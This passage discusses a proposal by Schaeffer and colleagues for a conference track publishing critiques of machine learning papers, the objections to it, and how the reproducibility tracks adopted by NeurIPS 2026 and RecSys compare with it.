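One objection to the proposal is that the main tracks already accept refutations and have given awards to some. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism and occasionally have ties to its authors. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposal's criteria are meant to exclude these, but requiring the criticised work to be influential would also exclude corrections to obscure papers that are wrong.

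Refutations can be wrong too. One team reported that a defence against adversarial examples called "Ensemble everything everywhere" was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Publicly linking a paper to a mistaken critique could unfairly damage it, which is a good reason to give its authors a formal right of reply.

NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in its 2025 position paper track and has since adopted something similar but narrower. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement, the reproducibility challenge became an official track of the 2026 conference, its first dedicated place at a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment, with presentations only at the conference's Sydney site. RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, also has a reproducibility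 track. Its *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* for 2026 invites comparisons with alternative baselines but directs papers whose main contribution is methodological to the main track.

Schaeffer and colleagues left the word "reproducibility" out of their track's name because a paper's results can be reproducible while its conclusions are wrong. NeurIPS's track also covers whether published claims generalise, so it could accept some such critiques. The min-p benchmark tests would probably fit, since they extended the original experiments to more models and settings. A paper consisting only of Farquhar and colleagues' proof about contrast-consistent search would fit less clearly, because it challenges the interpretation of the original results without rerunning any experiments.
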